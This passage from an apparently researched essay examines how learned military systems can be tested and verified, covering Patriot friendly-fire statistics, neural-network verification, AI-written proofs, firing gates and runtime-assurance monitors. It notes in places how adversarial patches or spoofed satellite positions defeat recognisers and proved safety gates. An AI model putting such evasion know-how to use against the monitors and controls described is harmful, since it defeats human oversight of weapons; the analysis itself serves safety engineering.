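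Later work in Britain reaches similar conclusions. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, by Ashmore (2014) of the UK's defence laboratory, replies in effect that modest levels are worth having. It shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and argues that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

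### Patriot in Iraq

The more often a system gets a chance to fail, the lower its failure rate has to be. Patriot, a US Army surface-to-air missile system, is a good example, although it was not a learned system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one.

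Patriot batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On 22 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British defence ministry's account in The Register (2004), the battery's crew mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers a coded radio challenge, had failed. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report recorded that US Central Command also blamed this system and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) recounts that on 2 April another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that appeared to be an enemy missile site.

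The Board could not determine the exact causes, because each incident involved a chain of failures and the data were often insufficient. However, it identified three weaknesses. The identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters. Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. That would have suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights during the campaign, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained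 mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened.

The Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough for even a very improbable failure to kill somebody. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. At a rate of one wrong engagement per million observations, a force should expect two or three wrong engagements in such a campaign. Reducing the expected number to 0.1 would require a rate of 1 in 25 million, and demonstrating that rate would take about 74 million trials without a failure, more than any test range could provide.

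The shootdowns were not pure bad luck, although that calculation makes them look that way. The identification system often failed in exercises that the Army could observe, but the shootdowns involved a rare combination of a friendly aircraft that didn't identify itself, a track that resembled a missile, and an isolated crew inclined to believe the screen. Testers might have found that combination by looking for it, without running millions of trials.

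The Board recommended repairing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over the battery, which would require new software, displays and training.

### Assumptions that a war breaks

The formula $p \approx 3/n$ holds only if the trials are independent, which is easy to overlook with video. Suppose that testers run a recogniser on 3,000 frames from 30 flights. Frames from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together because they show the same trucks in the same light. In the extreme case, the testers have only 30 trials. If they see no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, whereas counting each frame as a separate trial would put the upper limit at 0.1%.

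The sample must also resemble the conditions of use. Software might fail once in 10,000 trials in clear air but once in 20 in smoke. If 1% of the tests involve smoke, the overall failure rate will be about 0.06%. In a battle with smoke 40% of the time, the rate will be about 2%, over 30 times as high. Conditions can have a large effect on real systems too. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

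A more extreme example is an experimental US Air Force target recogniser, which Major General Daniel Simpson describes in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). It worked well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Simpson blamed the training data. The 90% in the headline was the software's confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate.

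Ten independent images from the overhead sensor would probably have exposed the problem, because a recogniser that really is 90% accurate will get five or fewer out of ten right less than 0.2% of the time. A million more oblique images would not have helped. Collecting the right images is harder for armed forces than for car makers, because photographs of Chinese or Russian missile launchers from every angle are scarcer than photographs of pedestrians.

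The worst problem is an opponent who chooses the inputs. A failure rate is an average weighted by how often each situation arises, but an enemy who discovers a situation that makes the system fail can produce it repeatedly. If a particular pattern of netting over a truck makes a recogniser label it a bus, it hardly matters that the pattern would turn up by chance only once in a million trucks. Against such an opponent, testers need to know how hard a failure is to find and exploit, which counting failure-free random trials doesn't measure.

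### Making scarce trials go further

The US Air Force was not well prepared for this kind of testing when the National Academies examined it in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The study found that the Air Force relied largely on "ad hoc and bespoke" procedures to test AI, and that testers persistently struggled to know which requirements to test against. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook offers a fuller set of methods, though it is only advisory. Its central recommendation is to alternate between large batches of cheap, simplified tests and small numbers of expensive, realistic ones. The cheap tests show where the system clearly works, where it clearly fails, and where the outcome is uncertain. Testers then focus their live trials on the uncertain cases, and if the live results disagree with the cheap ones, they look for a flaw in the simplified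 model.

Most of the cheap trials are simulations. The Department of Defense envisions fast simulations that examine a system over trillions of scenarios, but it wants them to complement live tests, not replace them. It advises testers to run the system's actual software inside the simulator where practical, to use simulators that the government owns, and to check that simulated results match live ones in both average and spread. One practical problem is that some decision software works properly only at real-time speed, which removes the main advantage of simulation, its speed.

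A simple inequality shows how far simulated trials can go. If a system fails in the field, then either the simulator would have shown the failure too, or the simulator was wrong about that situation. So

$$P(\text{failure in the field}) \le P(\text{failure in simulation}) + P(\text{simulator wrong}).$$

A billion clean simulated runs bring the first term on the right below 3 in a billion, but bounding the second term takes live trials. If testers make 300 live flights and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, they can say that the simulator is wrong less than 1% of the time, so the bound on failures in the field is also about 1%. That is hardly better than the bound they would get from 300 clean live flights without the simulator. To claim more, testers need a separate argument for trusting the simulator, perhaps that it models well-understood physics such as the flight of a shell.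 That argument is much weaker when the simulator has to model an enemy's behaviour or the look of a crowded street.

The live flights also have to be new. Fortune (2024) reports that the software in the X-62A, the AI-flown F-16 that took part in the dogfight trials, learns in a simulator, tests its conclusions in flight, and learns more from the flight data back in the simulator. This is a good way to improve the software, but if engineers have used a flight to correct the simulator, they can't also count it as an independent check of the corrected simulator.

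Designed experiments save trials in another way, by varying many conditions at once according to a plan. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and jamming or no jamming, make 1,024 combinations. A standard twelve-run design tests every pair of settings, such as night with jamming, three times. Testers can learn which conditions affect performance most. They learn very little about rare failures, because twelve flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 22%. They may also miss any failure that requires four particular settings together, because four conditions have 16 combinations and twelve flights cannot cover them all.

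Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random, and the guidebook covers several ways to do this. Software can look for the boundary where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. A "red team" can play the enemy. In failure-path testing, testers deliberately break something, such as a data link, and watch what happens. Patriot's testers might have begun with an aircraft whose identification system had failed and a Patriot battery cut off from its headquarters.

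Suppose, for illustration, that such dead transponders occur on 1 flight in 1,000, and that a battery wrongly fires on 1 in 50 of the aircraft that have them. That makes one shootdown per 50,000 flights, and testers sampling flights at random would need 150,000 without a shootdown to rule out a rate that high. If every trial has a dead transponder, they need only 150. But to convert that result into a rate for all flights, they have to know how often transponders fail, and an enemy may be able to change that by jamming. The trials also cover only the one route to failure that the testers thought of.

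Finding a failure proves that it exists, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because its value depends on the searchers' skill and budget. Searching is still the most relevant kind of test against an opponent, who will also be looking for failures. A good report would state how much effort went into the search and what the searchers knew about the system, so that a commander could compare the search with what the enemy is likely to manage.

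Bayesian statistics, which the Department of Defense also recommends, let testers combine new trials with what they already believed. The mathematics makes it easy to see how much work the prior belief is doing. A convenient prior has the density $b(1-p)^{b-1}$, where a larger $b$ expresses more confidence that failures are rare. After $n$ clean trials, the probability that the failure rate exceeds some limit $p_0$ is

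$$P(p > p_0 \mid n \text{ clean trials}) = (1-p_0)^{\,n+b}.$$

The prior therefore counts for exactly as much as $b$ extra clean trials. That may be reasonable if the testers have records of 2,000 clean trials of a nearly identical system and set $b$ at 2,000 or somewhat less. But if they have run 3,000 live trials and want to claim a failure rate below 1 in a million with 95% probability, $b$ has to be nearly 3 million. In that case 99.9% of the evidence is prior belief, so the claim is only as good as the reasons for that belief.

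The Pentagon also suggests plotting a system's failures over time as engineers improve it, and extrapolating the curve to estimate when the system will be good enough. Butler and Finelli rejected this method for one-in-a-billion requirements. It is easier to defend for predicting whether a drone that now fails in 1 flight in 50 will fail in only 1 in 100 by spring, although the Pentagon cautions in its guidebook that most such models leave out changes in the environment.

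Used together, these methods can support claims of a failure rate around 1 in 1,000 for a narrow, stable domain of use, and they can find many of the failures that random trials would miss. None of them can show that a learned system facing an active enemy fails only 1 time in a million without relying on untested assumptions. The Pentagon's guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very infrequent. It therefore calls for testing to continue after a system enters service, which means the first units to use the system will be helping to find out how often it fails.

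### Whether matching human error is enough

The Department of Defense's methods include human performance standards, such as requiring a weapon only to be no worse than trained soldiers. Showing that a weapon meets such a standard may still require these large numbers of trials.

For ordinary errors this makes testing much easier. In the data that Air Force Times cites, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time. Software could show that its error rate was below their 16% with 18 trials without an error, or with a few hundred trials if it made errors somewhat less often than they did. Maven, which was correct 60% of the time, would have failed such a test quickly. Software that can't pass it probably shouldn't be choosing targets.

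Comparing a system with people helps much less when failures are rare, because rare human failures are also hard to measure. Kalra and Paddock had a human benchmark only because Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year and the government counts the deaths. No comparable record exists of how often soldiers hold fire correctly, so nobody knows how often they shoot the wrong people per opportunity to do so. Even when the human rate is known, if it is as low as the rate of fatal crashes, showing that a system matches it takes the 275 million miles.

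Equal error rates can also produce very different amounts of harm. If 1,000 soldiers each make one decision and err 1% of the time, independently, they will make about ten mistakes in total and almost never more than 20. A thousand drones running the same software may share a flaw that appears only in certain conditions, say on one day in 100. Their average error rate is also 1%, but on that day all 1,000 may attack the wrong thing. An enemy who can recreate the conditions can trigger the failure whenever they want. Soldiers make correlated mistakes too, especially if they have had the same training, as the Patriot crews had, but a thousand people are unlikely to share a flaw as exactly as a thousand copies of one program do.

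Software that has the same error rate per target as a human analyst but handles ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes. A commander who wants to keep the number of wrongful deaths constant would need the error rate to fall by the same factor as the number of attacks rises, and each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many error-free trials to demonstrate.

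## What can be proved mathematically about a neural network

Random testing becomes impractical for failure rates much below 1 in 1,000. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, including any that would turn up once in a billion trials. Proof can rule out rare failures in some small networks that steer aircraft, contrary to the second premise of the infeasibility argument. The premise is mostly right for networks that recognise targets, though the size of the network is not the main reason.

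### A proof small enough to do by hand

Formal verification of a network means proving that every input in one stated set gives an output in another stated set. A program that attempts this, called a verifier, finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the first set whose output is outside the second), or runs out of time.

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$y = \max(0,\, 2x-1) + \max(0,\, 1-x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

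Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can cover every $x$ from 0 to 1 by tracking ranges, whereas testing a thousand values would leave the ones in between unchecked. Over that interval, $2x-1$ goes from $-1$ to 1, so the left-hand term lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand term also lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because it adds two maximums that never occur together. The left-hand term reaches 1 only at $x=1$, and the right-hand term only at $x=0$.

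Splitting the range at $x=0.5$ fixes this:

| Range of $x$ | Left-hand term | Right-hand term | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | at most 1 | at most 0.5 | at most 1.5 |

Every allowed $x$ falls in one of the two halves, so $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

The true maximum is 1, and a verifier can prove that without splitting if it bounds each term with a straight line instead of a fixed range. Between 0 and 1, the left-hand term is at most $x$, and the right-hand term is exactly $1-x$. Their sum is therefore at most $x + (1-x) = 1$. The best current verifiers compute linear bounds like these through every layer of a network, and split the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose.

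### Reluplex and aircraft that avoid each other

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) provided the founding case in *Reluplex*, using a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft electronics, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace the table in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

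Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had never failed, this would only have shown that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 500,000 encounters like those simulated.

Each hidden unit either passes its sum on or outputs zero. If a verifier fixes which of these each unit does, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. While searching for a counterexample, it temporarily allows values that violate the pass-or-zero rule, then corrects them. It splits a unit into two cases only when repeated corrections fail. Katz and colleagues found that they often needed to split only about a tenth of the units.

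| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | All proved | 8 hours and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
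| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but there the fault was in the requirement, which was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so one that had just recommended a turn might break this rule. The researchers later judged that acceptable, a decision a verifier can't make.

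The proofs also cover only the network's advice. Proving that aircraft following this advice avoid collisions requires a model of how they move, and Katz and colleagues left that proof for later work.

### NP-completeness, and the hypothesis that fell in October 2026

Katz and colleagues also state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as 3-SAT. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Researchers can turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every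 3-SAT formula, and most computer scientists doubt that any such method exists.

The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time that grows like $2^{cn}$ in the worst case for some fixed $c>0$, is false. It would have implied that verification also needs exponential time, since the network built from a formula is about as large as the formula. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026. A Claude model working without human input produced the core algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$.

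Claims that verifying networks must take exponential time have therefore lost their support if they relied on the hypothesis. The proof that verification is NP-complete still holds, because it works by translating one problem into another and doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

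Worst-case hardness was a poor predictor of how hard a particular network would be to verify. Reluplex had the same worst case but still proved most of the properties its developers tried to prove with it.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives a good picture of progress since Reluplex. The organisers scheduled VNN-COMP 2026 for July in Lisbon, but the most recent detailed results seem to be those of the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of tasks and seven verifiers that finished. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer cost 150. These are some of the networks entered, which is not the same as the networks on which the tools succeeded:

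| Network | Weights | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified two-dimensional quadrotor drone | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformer for tiny images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generator of road images, joined to a network that judges distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16, a standard image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

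The winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. It had about two minutes for each ACAS Xu task, some of which had originally taken days. These totals don't show how often verification would succeed on ordinary images, because the proposers of several task sets had removed the easy cases and many with obvious counterexamples.

The number of weights is also a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. One set includes networks of up to 67 million weights with only two inputs, and a verifier can divide a two-dimensional space into small pieces much more easily than one with 3,072 dimensions. This helps with learned control software, which often works from a handful of measurements. In one set of control tasks, the verifier has to show that a controller keeps a simulated machine safe from every starting state in a bounded region, rather than only near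 a few test points. These tasks have two to six dimensions, but a fighter in a dogfight has many more, including the opponent's actions.

Language models are far beyond this range. The vision transformer has the same basic design as a language model, but its proposers cut it down to two or three layers so that verifiers might be able to handle it, and it labels only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A language model with a billion weights is more than 10,000 times larger than this transformer. Another set tests whether a classifier recognises medical questions, or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The proof covers only this small classifier, which takes as input a list of numbers that a separate language model produces from each sentence.

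A few verifiers also gave wrong answers. Some of the disputes over answers arose from rounding, because the same input, run through the same network on different hardware, could break the requirement on one machine and meet it on another. The rounding differences are tiny, but a contractor who proves a property of a network on a server would still have to show that the property holds on the drone's chip. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

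### Certified robustness, and what lies outside it

Most of the image tasks concern robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network locally robust at an image $x$ if no small change to the image alters the label:

$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta.$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of one colour in one pixel, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed to any of these values. A proof of this property is called a robustness certificate. Brightness usually has 256 levels, and in the vision transformer tasks $\delta$ is one level. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are up to $3^{3072}$ altered images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. No tester could run them all. A certificate covers all of them, including any that an enemy might have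 computed in advance as an attack.

A robustness certificate shows that a network's label will stay the same under any small change to the image, but the label may still be wrong. Even a network that labelled every image "tank" would be perfectly robust. If a network labels an ambulance "armoured vehicle", a verifier may well prove that it will keep doing so under any such change.

Certificates also do not cover the kinds of change used in most battlefield deception. A printed patch on a truck's roof might occupy 1% of the picture, but it can change the pixels there by 200 levels, which puts the altered image far outside the certified set. Camouflage netting changes the whole outline of the truck. Some defences come with proofs for a different set, such as every image in which an attacker has repainted one square of up to a certain size, but that proof does not apply if the enemy uses two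 patches or a larger one.

New scenes are even harder to cover, because each certificate applies only to a particular photograph. One of the competition's sets tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves, which a drone designer would want to know, but the movements are as small as ten micrometres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels that far in half a microsecond. A weapon could in principle compute a new certificate for each image it takes, but the competition allows around 100 seconds for many of the image tasks. Each new certificate would also start from the image the camera received, with the patch already in it.

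### There is no formula for a civilian

Better verifiers will prove robustness for larger networks and larger changes, but they still won't be able to prove that an image doesn't show a civilian. A verifier can prove that no pixel change below a given size alters the label, because that statement is an inequality. To prove that an image doesn't show a civilian, it would need the set of all pixel arrays that do, and nobody can write that down. If somebody could, the definition would itself be a perfect recogniser, and there would be no need for the network. Some of what makes a person a civilian isn't even in the picture, since a farmer and a fighter may drive the same pickup.

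ACAS Xu did not have this problem because its inputs are physical measurements, so "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles and "near" as a range of distances. A camera supplies only brightness values, and the network has to infer what they represent.

Researchers have partly got round this by putting a second network, which generates images, in front of the one being verified. In the road-image task, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The test is whether the other network judges the distance correctly. A verifier can then cover every picture that the generator can make within the stated ranges. Something similar might work for "a bus seen from above at any angle". But the proof would cover only the generator's buses, so, as with simulated testing, somebody would still have to show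 that real ones look like them. An enemy will also try to make a bus or a missile launcher look unlike anything the generator can produce.

The second premise is right that nobody can prove a target recogniser free of rare mistakes, but wrong that the number of possible situations is the reason. A proof can cover an astronomical number of situations if someone can describe them. Nobody can do this for situations involving civilians, so the argument comes back to its first premise.

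### Proofs written by AI

Ordinary software is easier to specify than a recogniser, and until recently the main obstacle to verifying it was the labour required. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts spent years proving that it does exactly what its specification requires on every input.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to try to crash it, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input could cause such a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, as OpenNET's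 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports, and the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. A week later, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering the entire execution of a program compiled for the x86 processors found in most PCs. Human experts and AI models produced that proof together.

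Both projects work on compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. That would suit weapons, whose software may come from many contractors in several programming languages.

The guarantees are narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. They establish that the program exits normally, without crashes or memory errors. A target recogniser can exit normally and still label a bus as a missile launcher. AI could probably prove the code that runs a neural network free of crashes without much trouble, but the dangerous behaviour comes from the network's weights.

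Making proofs easier to produce also moves the difficulty to writing the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of an AI-written specification going wrong. Researchers gave a translation tool the false claim "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45) and asked for a formal version. The tool added the condition that $x$ is a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the "if" never applies and the false claim becomes provable. A weapon's specification could have the same flaw. "If the stop command arrives while the system is in state 7, the weapon stops" is provable for any program that never enters state 7, so proving it doesn't show that the weapon can be stopped.

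This kind of error is common. In a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus cite, leading models wrote specifications of real systems with almost perfect syntax, but the specifications scored only about 46% on matching the code. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved and the parts taken on trust. A defence ministry could require this in its contracts now. It would also need people who can read the specifications, though these are far shorter than 180 million lines.

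### Proving the software around the network

Defenders of formal methods have a good reply to all this, which is to leave the network alone and prove things about the simple software around it. Suppose that a recogniser outputs $r$, which is true when it wants to attack. A short program, the gate, decides whether to pass the firing signal $F$ on to the weapon:

$$F = r \;\text{and}\; (p \in A) \;\text{and}\; (t \le T) \;\text{and}\; (k < N) \;\text{and not}\; s.$$

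Here $p$ is the weapon's position, $A$ is the approved area, $t$ is the time since launch, $k$ is the number of attacks so far, and $s$ is true once a stop command has arrived. Whatever the value of $r$, $F$ can be true only if the weapon is inside the area, its time has not run out, it has attacks left, and no stop command has arrived. The one-line proof allows the network to output anything, so it still holds if the network is retrained, if it gains a billion weights, or if an enemy uses a perfect adversarial patch.

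The engineering takes longer, because someone has to prove that the compiled gate computes $F$, that no other part of the program can send the firing signal, and that a memory error elsewhere can't overwrite the gate. The seL4 team proved these kinds of properties by hand, and AI can increasingly help to prove them. The same approach suits a monitor that takes over from a learned controller near a safety limit, if the monitor is also simple. A proof can give the assurance about such a program's logic that Butler and Finelli showed testing could not, although the hardware may still fail.

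This largely meets Directive 3000.09's requirements on time and geographic area, and goes part of the way towards a dependable stop. It does not protect a crew surrendering inside the approved area, because checking for surrender would require adding another recogniser to the formula. The gate also depends on accurate sensor data. If an enemy fakes the satellite signal, the reported position $p$ can be inside the area while the drone is over a town. The gate would then let the drone fire, even though the proof is still valid.

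## Monitoring a system in operation and overriding it

A proved gate can stop a weapon from firing outside its approved area, but it cannot keep the vehicle carrying the weapon inside that area. A boat at full speed takes time to stop, so something has to start braking early enough. The fourth premise of the infeasibility argument, that nobody can catch and stop a learned system's failures in time, is wrong for some failures that instruments can measure. One counterexample has been in use on the F-16 since 2014. The premise is much closer to the truth for failures such as mistaking a civilian for a fighter.

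### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, checked system that overrides it near a safety limit. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to steer the system to a fail-safe condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out the usual design, known as the Simplex architecture. Many times a second, it goes through these steps:

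1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command such as "full throttle".
2. A backup controller works out its own safe command, such as "brake hard".
3. The monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the vehicle, and checks whether the backup could still rescue it from there.
4. If so, a switch passes on the proposed command. If not, it passes on the backup's.

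The check in step 3 depends on the recoverable set, $R$, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. This set is smaller than the set of states that are safe at the moment. A boat one metre short of a border and heading for it at 20 metres a second hasn't broken any rule yet, but no backup can save it. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

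$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{complex}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } R,\\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A vehicle that starts in $R$ therefore stays there, because any proposed command that would take it out of $R$ triggers the backup, which by definition keeps it in $R$. As with the proof of the firing gate, this argument does not depend on how the neural network behaves, so it still holds after retraining. It does depend on correct sensor readings, an accurate prediction and a working backup. Some designs avoid having to verify the backup in advance by computing a complete safe path at every step and keeping the latest one in case the next computation fails.

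### A drone boat approaching a border

Take a drone boat that travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes half a second to react. It covers $20^2/(2 \times 2) = 100$ metres while braking and another $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ metres before the brakes bite. The monitor must therefore act at least 110 metres before the boundary. For speed $v$, braking $a$ and delay $\tau$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau.$$

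The formula is easy, but choosing the right numbers to put into it is less so.

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, as above | 110 m |
| 30 m/s | 240 m |
| 20 m/s, but heavy seas reduce braking to 1.5 m/s² | 143 m |
| 20 m/s, but the boat is still accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay | 120.5 m |

If heavy seas weaken the brakes and the monitor still waits until 110 metres, the boat crosses the border at 10 m/s, half its original speed. The last row shows a problem that is easier to overlook. The basic formula assumes a steady speed during the delay, but an untrusted controller may be accelerating. The monitor has to allow for this, for errors in the position fix, and for the time between checks. Each allowance makes the boat safer but keeps it further from the border, which it may be there to patrol.

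Stopping is an option for a boat, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup controller has to manoeuvre it, usually by turning or climbing.

### Control barrier functions

The Simplex switch is abrupt, since the complex controller has full authority until the last moment and then none. A control barrier function allows the monitor to step in gradually. It is a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the monitor permits only commands that satisfy

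$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

for some constant $k > 0$. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt}$, so $h$ never becomes negative.

For the boat, ignoring the delay, let $h = x - v^2/2a$, where $x$ is the distance to the border. This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If $u$ is the boat's acceleration towards the border, the condition becomes

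$$u \le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $k = 0.1$ per second and the boat doing 20 m/s, the monitor blocks further acceleration at 300 metres. If the boat were still doing 20 m/s at 200 metres, it would have to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 100 metres it would have to brake at the full 2 m/s².

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flying a system of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. They believe it was the first use of the method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly predicted whether that turn would still keep the aircraft inside its limits, and mixed more of the turn into the pilot's commands as the margin shrank. In one test, the pilot deliberately tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In others, the pilot tried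 to bank across an invisible fence. The aircraft stayed inside the altitude limits and the fence at all 14 test points, over five flights.

The aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues trace this to their model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass, leaves out wind and simplifies the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, so the real aircraft can still exceed a limit. An extra margin would probably have fixed the problem. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control passed back and forth between pilot and software.

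In these flights, the software supervised a human pilot, although it is also meant to supervise AI. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related filter to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Twelve pilots saved from the ground

The system with the longest record in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), also supervises people. It compares an F-16's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot is the untrusted controller because hard turns can make pilots faint.

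The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science describes two cases in which the pilot lost consciousness over the Nevada range. The software took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft.

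Auto GCAS works and has saved lives, but a list of saves doesn't show how often it fails, because the list leaves out crashes it didn't prevent and pull-ups that weren't needed. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain. It estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but a dozen saves are too few to confirm such a precise figure.

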